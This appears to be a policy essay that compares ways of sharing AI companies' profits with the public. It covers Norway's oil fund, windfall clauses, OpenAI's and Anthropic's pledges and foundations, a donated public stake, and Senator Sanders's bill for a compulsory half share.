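Norway depends on its fund more each year. Withdrawals covered 21.5 percent of budget spending in 2024, and the 2026 budget proposal raised that share to 26.8 percent. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* says this makes the budget more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund's value. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund shrank by 670 billion kroner, more than the government plans to withdraw in 2027. Norway's fiscal rule lets the government adjust withdrawals over several years, so one bad quarter changes little, but a lasting crash would eventually mean lower spending or higher taxes.

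### Norway as a shareholder

Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and may generally hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. It announces its votes five days before each meeting and usually sides with management. In 2024, however, it voted against ExxonMobil's lead independent director after the company sued shareholders who had filed a climate proposal, and in 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth up to $1 trillion. Other shareholders re-elected the director and approved the package.

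*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) argues that the fund's large stakes do not seem to have made oil companies greener, and that dependence on those companies has held Norway back from climate action. It offers no data for either claim. The first is probably right, but a shareholder with one or two percent of the votes could hardly have changed ExxonMobil on its own. Equinor is a better test because the Norwegian state has enough votes to replace its board. In early 2025 Equinor halved its planned investment in renewable and low-carbon energy and raised its target for oil and gas production, and the government let it. The government's stated goal for Equinor is the highest possible return over time, within sustainable limits, so the case mainly shows that an owner who wants income will not use its votes for much else.

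The second claim is harder to judge. Norway introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1991 and now charges about $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide from gas burned on its offshore platforms, which is strict treatment of an industry that pays for so much. But most of the emissions from Norwegian oil occur when customers burn it, and Norway has kept issuing licenses to look for more. It might have done the same without a fund, since the tax revenue from oil is reason enough to keep drilling.

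A dispute over technology shares is stronger evidence that dependence changes what a government will do. Under guidelines dating from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should exclude for serious violations, such as contributing to human rights abuses, and Norges Bank made the final decision. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli military used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The council planned to look next at technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, over their work for the Israeli government. On November 4 parliament suspended the exclusions.

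Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the rules were suspended so that the fund would not have to sell shares. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reported that the seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of the fund's shares, and that Stoltenberg feared selling one of them would threaten the welfare state. The US government had also complained about the Caterpillar sale. Stoltenberg later said that up to $230 billion in holdings had been at risk. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said they had never been at risk (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). If Hellestveit is right, the fear of losing income was enough for parliament to suspend its own rules.

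The suspension is still in force. Norges Bank can talk to companies, vote against their boards and sell shares for ordinary investment reasons, but it can't exclude anyone on ethical grounds. In October 2026 a government committee proposed a permanent replacement. The council would still assess companies but no longer recommend exclusion, and the bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The council's advice would also no longer be public (Tollersrud, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, 2026). The government has not yet made its own proposal, and two parties it needs to pass its budget object to parts of the plan.

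### How far AI resembles oil

Norway can take 78 percent of oil profits because the oil is under its own seabed. If a company dislikes the terms and leaves, the oil stays and another company will pump it. An AI lab, by contrast, can build its next data center abroad or book its profits there. The closest AI equivalent to an oil field is a site that already has a large power connection, because the site can't be moved. A state could charge for the use of such sites as Norway charges for oil, but the charge would capture only a small part of AI income.

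After more than fifty years, Norway has produced only about half of its recoverable oil and gas, and it can leave the rest in the ground while it argues about terms. AI servers and models, however, age quickly, so a state that takes a decade to agree on its share may find that the income has moved to another company. Direct ownership like Norway's would also be expensive. A state with a 10 percent partnership in everything Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are building would owe about $73 billion for 2026 alone.

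The strongest reason for caution is the risk that tax revenue and fund income could fall together. Norway sells oil and buys shares in thousands of foreign companies, so a fall in the oil price reduces its tax income without ruining the fund. Suppose a government gets $100 a year from taxing AI companies and $100 from a public fund, and then AI profits and share prices halve. If the fund holds only AI shares, total income falls from $200 to $100. If 15 percent of the fund is in AI and the rest keeps its value, total income falls to about $142.

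An AI fund could copy Norway by gradually selling its AI shares and buying other assets, but it would give up the votes and much of the future growth that was the reason for holding the shares. Norway's fund is also still exposed to the AI industry. Its deputy chief, Trond Grande, said in October that a backlash against AI, or an accident that slowed its adoption, would hurt stock markets, according to 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元* (2026). The fund holds slightly less of some large technology companies than its benchmark index does.

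The size of the fund needed also depends on how many people it pays. Paying every American the $1,200 that Alaskans received in 2026 would cost about $410 billion a year. At Alaska's withdrawal rate of 5 percent, that would require a fund of $8.2 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value when it went public.

Norway and Alaska both had working courts, tax offices and elected governments before the oil money came, unlike many of the oil monarchies studied by rentier state theorists. Those institutions have protected the capital but did much less to protect the promises attached to it. Alaska abandoned its dividend formula and Norway suspended its ethics rules, both by lawful means. The United States also has working institutions, but Schena (2026) points out in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that the income from the federal government's current shareholdings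 has no assigned use. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, doubts that Washington now has the consensus and discipline to run such a fund for AI.

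## Windfall clauses and other voluntary promises by AI companies

A private company can often promise to share its profits, and later withdraw the promise, without asking anyone outside the company, whereas Alaska's governor and Norway's parliament had to act in public to set aside the promises attached to their funds. The most detailed plan for such a company promise is the windfall clause, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe and colleagues worked it out in full in 2020.

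### How the clause would work

The company signs a contract with a distributor, an organization that will receive the money and spend it for the benefit of humanity. Each year's payment depends on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of world output. The rates work like income tax brackets, so a higher rate applies only to the profit above its threshold. The last column of the table shows what a company would owe on a profit of $3 trillion if world output were $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

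| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Payment on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Anything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company owes $370.8 billion, about 12 percent of its profit. Shared equally, that would give everyone in the world about $45 a year.

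The brackets O'Keefe and colleagues offer as an illustration have very high thresholds. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the first bracket. Nvidia, with a net profit of about $120 billion last year, would have owed little or nothing. In Peterson's demanding case for Anthropic, the company eventually keeps about $370 billion a year. The clause would take roughly $2.5 billion of that, or 30 cents for each person in the world. Anthropic could therefore do as well as its investors hope without ever making a large payment.

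The clause also raises much less money if several companies share the income, as chip makers, cloud companies and labs do now. A single company earning $6 trillion a year in AI profits would owe about $971 billion. Five signatories earning $1.2 trillion each would owe only $54 billion in total, because none would reach the 20 percent rate. Applying the rates to the signatories' combined profits would fix this, but rivals would then have to agree on how to divide the payment.

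O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute the money. They want the distributor to spend it effectively and answer to the public, perhaps through elections for some of its managers or a right for individuals to challenge it in court. They would let it spend only part of the money on a basic income, because the charity evaluator GiveWell found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash. A signed clause would therefore not guarantee anyone an income, even in a year when the company paid.

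### Why a company might sign early

To show how little an early promise would cost, O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year and multiply the total by the 1 percent chance. The expected cost is $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

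That figure depends heavily on how likely the company is to owe the money and when payments would start. By the same method, a 10 percent chance of owing the same amount starting in ten years would cost $170 billion today, more than 260 times as much. It may already be too late for a lab that investors value at more than a trillion dollars to make such a promise cheaply.

In return the company gets goodwill from employees, customers and governments years before it has to pay anything. It may also avoid special taxes or expropriation, which governments would face strong pressure to impose if a company earned such profits amid mass unemployment. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a mining company in the Belgian Congo, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. Fearing criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government money for social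 welfare in 1946. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

### How a company could avoid paying

The simplest way for a company to avoid paying under a windfall clause would be to book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. Selling the valuable AI system to an outsider would not help the company much either, since the sale price would count as profit.

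Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A lab that spends its whole surplus on research and training the next model reports no profit and owes nothing, and it may want to do this even without the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it had no profit, but it could pay in new shares, which would dilute the other owners' stakes.

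Shareholders might also sue to stop a payment, arguing that the directors gave away the company's money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gives directors wide discretion over gifts, but its courts expect the amounts to be reasonable. In one case they let a company's museum gift stand although one side put it at 15 to 17 percent of net income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options that later became worth billions. That sounds right for a company with a 1 percent chance of a windfall, but a board that signed now would have a weaker defense because the odds are much higher.

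A later board could not cancel a binding contract on its own, but it could ask the distributor to accept new terms. If the company chose the distributor's managers, or paid for its work in the meantime, the distributor might well agree. The intended beneficiaries are not parties to the contract, so they could do little about the change unless the contract gave them a right to sue.

A determined distributor would still face one of the richest companies in history. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that such a company could outlast its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and even give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. Those terms might help with an ordinary dispute over accounts, but they would do little against a company willing to ignore a judgment.

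Signing could also put a company at a disadvantage, since investors would prefer a rival that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the distributor in shares that rank below those of new investors. This would probably change little, because the cost to investors is much the same whether the company pays in shares or cash. A company can sell shares to fund a cash payment or use cash to buy shares back.

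### Sharing the prize of an AI race

If every leading developer signed, the clause might also make them less eager to beat each other. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two identical rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, and the loser receives a share *S* of it. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

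- Winner: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Loser: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares winning with losing. Each player prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. If the winner keeps everything, both players will rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, even though the winner of a prize that size expects to lose 50. The winner would break even only with a prize of 120, and deployment would benefit the two players together only if the prize exceeded 220.

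Sharing the prize raises the threshold at which companies rush. If the loser gets 20 percent of the prize, the threshold rises from 20 to 33. To raise it to 220, the winner must give up about 45 percent. In Tan's formula, the required share approaches half as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Tan cites the windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but in the model the money goes to the losing rival, while O'Keefe and colleagues would give it to the public. A donation makes winning slightly less attractive but doesn't make losing easier to bear. In the same example, if both players had promised 20 percent to charity, they would start to rush at 25. With the 12 percent payment from the $3 trillion example, they would start at about 23.

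The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes almost everything. So far the leading labs have overtaken one another repeatedly, and the company in second place has still made a lot of money. Tan also has countries in mind, chiefly the United States and China, and an American company's contract with a charity would not reassure the Chinese government. Even if the players agreed to share, the loser would have to trust a winner that, by assumption, dominates it militarily and economically. The general point is still plausible, since a developer that can tolerate coming second has less reason to cut corners on safety, but the model gives little reason to think a clause of the proposed size would make much difference.

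Tan's other remedy relies less on trust. Each developer would deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one developer. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still make both developers more cautious.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

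OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it changed from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the arrangement as a precedent for their windfall clause.

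In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, which would let that investor keep the full $3 billion. OpenAI dropped the promise before it had any profits to distribute. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated conditions before allowing the change.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a large stake in it. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI said at the time of the change that the foundation would get these extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after fifteen years. This is fairly close to a windfall clause, with the advantage that reinvested profits still count if they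 raise the share price.

The foundation has so far given away very little of this wealth. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), which draws on a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. If it spent 5 percent of its assets each year, the rate at which Alaska withdraws from its fund, it would spend more than $8 billion a year. It would probably have to sell shares in OpenAI, which is not yet listed, and each sale would reduce its stake in the company's future growth.

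### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter. This should help them defend a large gift in court, but it doesn't oblige them to make one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Through the board, the trust can influence how Anthropic makes money, but its shares carry no right to the profits.

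The trust's power also has limits. The founders' special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If both groups opposed a costly promise, the trustees might not be able to keep it in force.

Anthropic has committed 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, to a Public Benefit Fund. These shares are worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares. Their pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and $112 billion at the November offer price.

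Anthropic's founders can still withdraw their giving pledges. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The founders may well be sincere, but a charity that planned its budget around the money would have little to rely on if one of them lost interest, divorced or died.

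Employees may also give a great deal. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the rising value of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until next spring, and a fall in the share price before then would shrink their gifts.

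### What owners will agree to

Although enormous for philanthropy, these sums are small for a post-work program. Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledge were together worth about $182 billion at the offer price. If the recipients invested all of it and spent 5 percent a year, they would have about $9 billion a year to spend, or $27 for each American, and nobody has promised to spend it on household incomes.

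Voluntary promises don't require a capable tax office or an election victory, and companies can send the money to countries that could never tax an American lab. But the owners decide how much to offer, and they are unlikely to offer half of their company. If the pledge is revocable, they also have to agree again when the payment is due, and refusing then would save them far more than refusing at the start.

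An irrevocable gift of shares to an independent charity removes that second decision, because the owner cannot take the shares back. The charity also doesn't have to argue over how the company calculates its profits. Anthropic's founders could turn their pledge into such a gift as soon as any limits on transfers allow. Because their control comes from their special share, they could give away most of their fortune and still run the company.

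## A small donated stake: OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

An AI company can also give shares to the government to hold for the public. OpenAI has discussed such a gift with the Trump administration, most recently reported as 5 percent of the company. The gift would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but at OpenAI's current valuation it would pay each American only about $7 a year.

### From a presidential order to talks with OpenAI

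In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a US sovereign wealth fund. According to Prospect, Trump suggested the fund could buy TikTok, and economists on the left and right warned that it would add to the national debt. Norway's government had oil money to save, but the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow whatever it invested.

The administration found other ways to acquire shares. It used the CHIPS Act to take 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though other chip stocks had also done well. For other companies, the administration has used the Defense Production Act or converted federal loans into shares, according to American Action Forum's *AI*. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump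 agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number of companies in which the government has a stake at roughly 20. Some of these stakes are warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, or "golden shares", which carry special powers such as a veto.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the administration part of the company in 2025. According to Semafor, he envisioned a cross between Alaska's Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children created by the 2025 tax law. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea in a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. The paper leaves open where the fund's first assets would come from and calls its proposals "early and exploratory".

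In 2025, Anthropic suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the phrase to support a much larger public stake in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his Senate office. More recently, Anthropic has argued for giving everyone a capital account, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

The news outlet NOTUS revealed the government's talks on June 4, 2026, two days after Sanders announced a bill to give the public a half share. Trump confirmed the talks the next day and said the plan "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. In early July, the Financial Times reported the 5 percent figure and said OpenAI wanted other labs to give a similar share. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they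 were very preliminary.

Altman has had less success with the other labs. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic in June as "sitting it out". A month later, Anthropic, Google and Meta had shown no sign of joining, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has, however, set aside about 5 percent of its shares for charity through its own Public Benefit Fund.

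OpenAI and the government seem not to have reached an agreement by early December. Meanwhile, OpenAI has had trouble raising money from private investors. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors offered in September to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has since lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and is seeking up to $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

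### How the gift would work

OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would not have to pay for them. If the company issued new shares, its existing owners would bear the cost through dilution. Forkast reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. After a 5 percent gift, the foundation would own 24.7 percent and Microsoft about 25.7 percent. About a quarter of the gift would therefore come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public. The state attorneys general who oversee the foundation would have good reason to ask what it got in return.

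It is unclear whether the government's shares would carry votes, but Forkast expects the government to be a passive owner. Votes would make little difference with a stake this small, because the foundation appoints and removes OpenAI's directors. To gain real influence, the government would have to negotiate for specific powers, such as those of a golden share.

The April paper says the fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and businesses that use AI. But a fund that starts with only OpenAI shares has to sell some before it can buy anything else. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 percent stake is worth $62.5 billion, so moving half of it into other assets would mean selling about $31 billion of OpenAI stock. That is considerably more than OpenAI is now struggling to raise. The fund would probably have to wait for OpenAI's listing and then sell gradually.

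Citizens could receive the returns in cash, as Alaskans do, or the government could put shares directly into Trump Accounts. If it divided the $62.5 billion equally among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, each would get a one-time grant of about $860 in stock, but a fifty-year-old who had just lost a job to AI would get nothing. A cash dividend would reach that person too, but would provide only $7.

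Congress would almost certainly have to approve the plan. The government acquired its Intel shares under a law that already provided money for chip makers, and no similar law covers AI labs. American Action Forum argues that Congress would have to create the fund, name an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for investing, selling and using the proceeds. The president also can't pay a dividend from federal money without Congress's approval. A vote would take time, but it would let Congress decide what the shares are for before the government receives them.

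Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also quotes a much more ambitious suggestion from Altman for filling such a fund, which is to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares. If a company issues new shares to the fund each year equal to 2.5 percent of all its shares after the issue, the fund's existing holding is diluted by 2.5 percent each time, but its total stake still grows. If the fund never sells, its stake after *n* years is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

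That comes to almost 5 percent after two years, 22 percent after ten and half the company after 28. Unlike a single gift, the levy would also offset dilution from share sales to other investors. OpenAI's owners would lose far more under this plan than under the one Altman took to the White House.

### Shares in exchange for land, permits or power

The government could also ask for shares in return for something the labs need. The closest precedent is a spring 2026 deal with the quantum computing industry, in which the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, the chip maker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares. GlobalFoundries will reportedly give the government about 1 percent of its stock, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

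AI labs need electricity and places to build more than they need grants of that size. In its April paper, OpenAI asks governments to speed up construction of energy infrastructure and suggests subsidies and investment credits. A government could offer federal land with a power connection and take shares as payment. The labs have little spare cash, so they might prefer giving up shares to paying rent.

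Such trades would probably produce small stakes. If getting a site two years early is worth $5 billion to OpenAI, the company should be willing to pay up to $5 billion in shares, or 0.4 percent of its stock. To get 5 percent this way, the government would have to provide advantages worth $62.5 billion. The shares would also no longer be free, because the public would have given up land or power it could have leased for cash.

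Trading permits for shares is worse than trading land for them. The government can reasonably sell or lease a site it owns, but it is supposed to grant a permit because the project meets legal standards for safety, pollution and grid use. If companies can speed up that decision by giving the government shares, a lab worth a trillion dollars can do so with a tiny fraction of its stock, while a startup may have nothing the government wants. Neighbors who object to a data center would also face officials with a financial reason to approve it.

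### What 5 percent would pay

The table assumes that the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year, Norway's original limit, and divides the money from a 5 percent stake among about 342 million US residents. The last row uses a figure from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, in which Bernie Sanders's Senate office values half of the AI businesses covered by the bill at $7 trillion, which implies $14 trillion for all of them.

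| Companies that give 5 percent | Total value | Value of the stake | Yearly payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.75 trillion | $137.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $16 |
| All companies covered by the Sanders bill | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 |

US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. At that rate, they earn the second row's yearly payout of $5.5 billion in about four hours. Even if the public owned OpenAI and Anthropic outright, a 4 percent payout would give each resident only $322 a year.

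Paying a living income from the fund would require extraordinary growth in the contributing companies' value. Giving every resident $16,000 a year, roughly the federal poverty line for a person living alone, would cost about $5.5 trillion a year and take a fund of $137 trillion. A 5 percent stake would be worth that much only if the companies were together worth about $2,700 trillion, more than 20 times the world's yearly output. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to become about a thousand times as valuable as they are now.

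At 15 percent a year, $16 would take 49 years to grow to $16,000. That is the growth rate for the whole economy on the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues describe. If prices stayed the same, the $16,000 would still buy today's necessities. But if the rest of the economy had grown just as fast, it would be as small a share of the average income as $16 is today.

Dilution would slow the fund further. If OpenAI covered its projected $278 billion shortfall to 2030 entirely by selling shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation, a 5 percent public stake would shrink to about 4.1 percent. If OpenAI's value then reached $12.5 trillion, the fund could pay each resident about $60 a year, instead of $73 with an undiluted stake.

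### The case against accepting

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in AI companies with such heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's internal documents had projected $44 billion of losses from 2023 to 2029, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The description would fit if the government bought new shares, because the companies would receive the money, but a donated stake gives OpenAI no cash. The description also fits Anthropic poorly, since its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026.

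The gift could still make a later rescue more likely, as The Decoder points out. The government would have little financial reason to attempt one. If OpenAI were about to collapse and $100 billion of public money would restore its value to $500 billion, the government's 5 percent would then be worth $25 billion. The government would lose $75 billion unless it got more shares for its money. The political pressure might be stronger, especially if millions of families could see OpenAI stock falling in their children's Trump Accounts. Congress could bar the fund from investing new money in a donor company, although a later Congress could lift the ban in a crisis.

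Another objection is that OpenAI would be buying protection from regulation. When the Financial Times reported the 5 percent offer, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Prospect suggests that the company might also hope for a ban on Chinese competitors. The gift would only have to raise OpenAI's value by about 5.3 percent to pay for itself, because the existing owners' remaining 95 percent would then be worth as much as the whole company was before. An earlier release date for one important model might raise it that much.

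Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". They know the companies well, but they have a reason to dislike the gift because it would dilute their shares. Altman first made the offer in 2025, before the dispute over model releases, which suggests that the dispute was not the original motive.

The timing of OpenAI's stock-market listing looks suspicious too. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, four days after the talks became public. New investors might expect a government that owned shares to treat the company kindly. But there is also an innocent reason to make the gift before listing. OpenAI can now negotiate with a fairly small group of large owners, whereas after a listing it would have many more shareholders who could object or sue. Fortune (2026)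 quotes the company saying that some things it wants to do are "likely easier as a private company".

A 5 percent stake would give voters almost no financial reason to oppose regulation. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the yearly payment would fall from $7.31 to $6.58. The conflict between owning a company and regulating it grows with the size of the stake. At this size, the greater risk is that officials feel they owe OpenAI something or want to announce a deal.

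In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the fund would put every citizen into a generative AI mutual fund and tie social programs to the industry's success. But the shares would be donated, so the public wouldn't lose any money it had paid in. If OpenAI and Anthropic shares fell by 70 percent, the $16 payment would fall to about $5, which would do little harm. A crash would do serious harm only if the fund had grown large enough for people to depend on it, or if the government had borrowed to expand it.

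The Fulcrum recommends that kind of borrowing. It argues that a single 5 percent gift is too small and would be used up after ten years, so the government should regularly sell ten-year Treasury notes and invest the proceeds. A gift need not run out if the fund spends only its real return, as Norway tries to do. Borrowing would give the fund more to invest but expose the public to losses. If the government borrows $100 billion at 4.5 percent and lets the interest build up, it will owe $155 billion after ten years. If the investments earn 8 percent a year, they will grow to $216 billion and the public will gain $61 billion. If they lose half their value, taxpayers will owe $105 billion more than the fund holds.

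The best argument for accepting the donated stake is that the public would share in AI's growth without paying for it. Even $62.5 billion is worth having, and if AI companies become far more profitable than investors expect, the stake will rise in value before Congress agrees on any new tax. The Intel shares show how quickly such a holding can grow, although one company's gains in a rising market are weak evidence of how another company's shares will perform.

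The Fulcrum also warns that AI executives could cite the gift as proof that they had tried to repair the harm their products do. OpenAI's paper proposes the fund alongside higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich and on lasting corporate profits from AI, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. But OpenAI's support for a policy on paper is weak evidence of how it will act when legislators consider that policy. Salvaggio points out that the paper recommends audits and incident reporting for AI developers, but that OpenAI had earlier lobbied California's governor to veto a bill requiring both.

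## A compulsory half share: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer of shares compulsory and ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would require every large AI company to give the Treasury half of its stock. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, and Congress could spend up to 5 percent of their value each year. Munis (2026) reported in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Sam Altman told Sanders the public should own part of the AI companies, but not half. In mid-August, the bill was still with the Finance Committee and had only one listed sponsor (BillTrack50, 2026).

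Sanders took the idea from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they proposed that AI firms pay a one-time tax in shares, partly as compensation for the writing and other data the firms had used without permission. The professors left the rate to politicians but did not want the government to have a controlling stake.

### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the chips and computers inside them, large AI models, or advanced robots. A large model is one whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve. The bill covers companies that distribute or sell such a model as well as those that develop it, so a cloud company that resells a lab's model would count. The robotics category has no computing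 threshold, so a manufacturer of self-driving tractors could owe half its stock.

The tax covers chip makers, cloud businesses and labs, so the fund would share in the profit from AI whichever of them ends up with it.

To keep companies from hiding AI sales to stay below the threshold, the bill requires large business customers to report their AI purchases and suppliers to the tax authorities. It also adds together the sales of companies under common ownership, so a firm can't get under the threshold by splitting itself up.

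### New shares and matching shares

A company with 100 shares must create 100 new shares and give them all to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. It can't pay by handing over 50 existing shares instead. Whenever it later issues shares, including to employees, it must give the Treasury an equal number. The table shows the company's shares through the tax and a later grant of 10 shares to employees.

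| Stage | Original owners | Staff | Treasury | Total shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After the tax | 100 (50%) | 0 | 100 (50%) | 200 |
| After the staff grant | 100 (45.5%) | 10 (4.5%) | 110 (50%) | 220 |

Without the bill, the same grant would give employees 9.1 percent of the company. To give them that much under the bill, the company would have to issue about 22 shares to employees and another 22 to the Treasury. The matching rule protects the public from the dilution that a one-time donated stake would suffer, but it makes paying employees in shares much more expensive for the other owners.

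A company that underpays would owe enough extra shares to bring the Treasury's stake to at least 60 percent. The penalty for not filing a tax return is $1 million, a negligible amount for a trillion-dollar company.

### Separating AI from everything else

The Sanders bill would take a half share of Google's AI business but not of its advertising business, so it gives companies 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. Afterwards the AI company could not run, finance or own part of any other kind of business, and no company in another business could own it. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982, and its regional telephone companies were easier to separate from it than a search engine is from the model that writes its answers.

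The rule would also break up the ownership ties between the labs and their suppliers. Amazon could keep its 14.6 percent of Anthropic only by moving the shares into its new AI company. A court that read the rule literally might decide that making grants or investing is another line of business, which would stop the OpenAI Foundation or an ordinary investment fund from holding AI shares. Congress would have to fix that wording before the bill could work.

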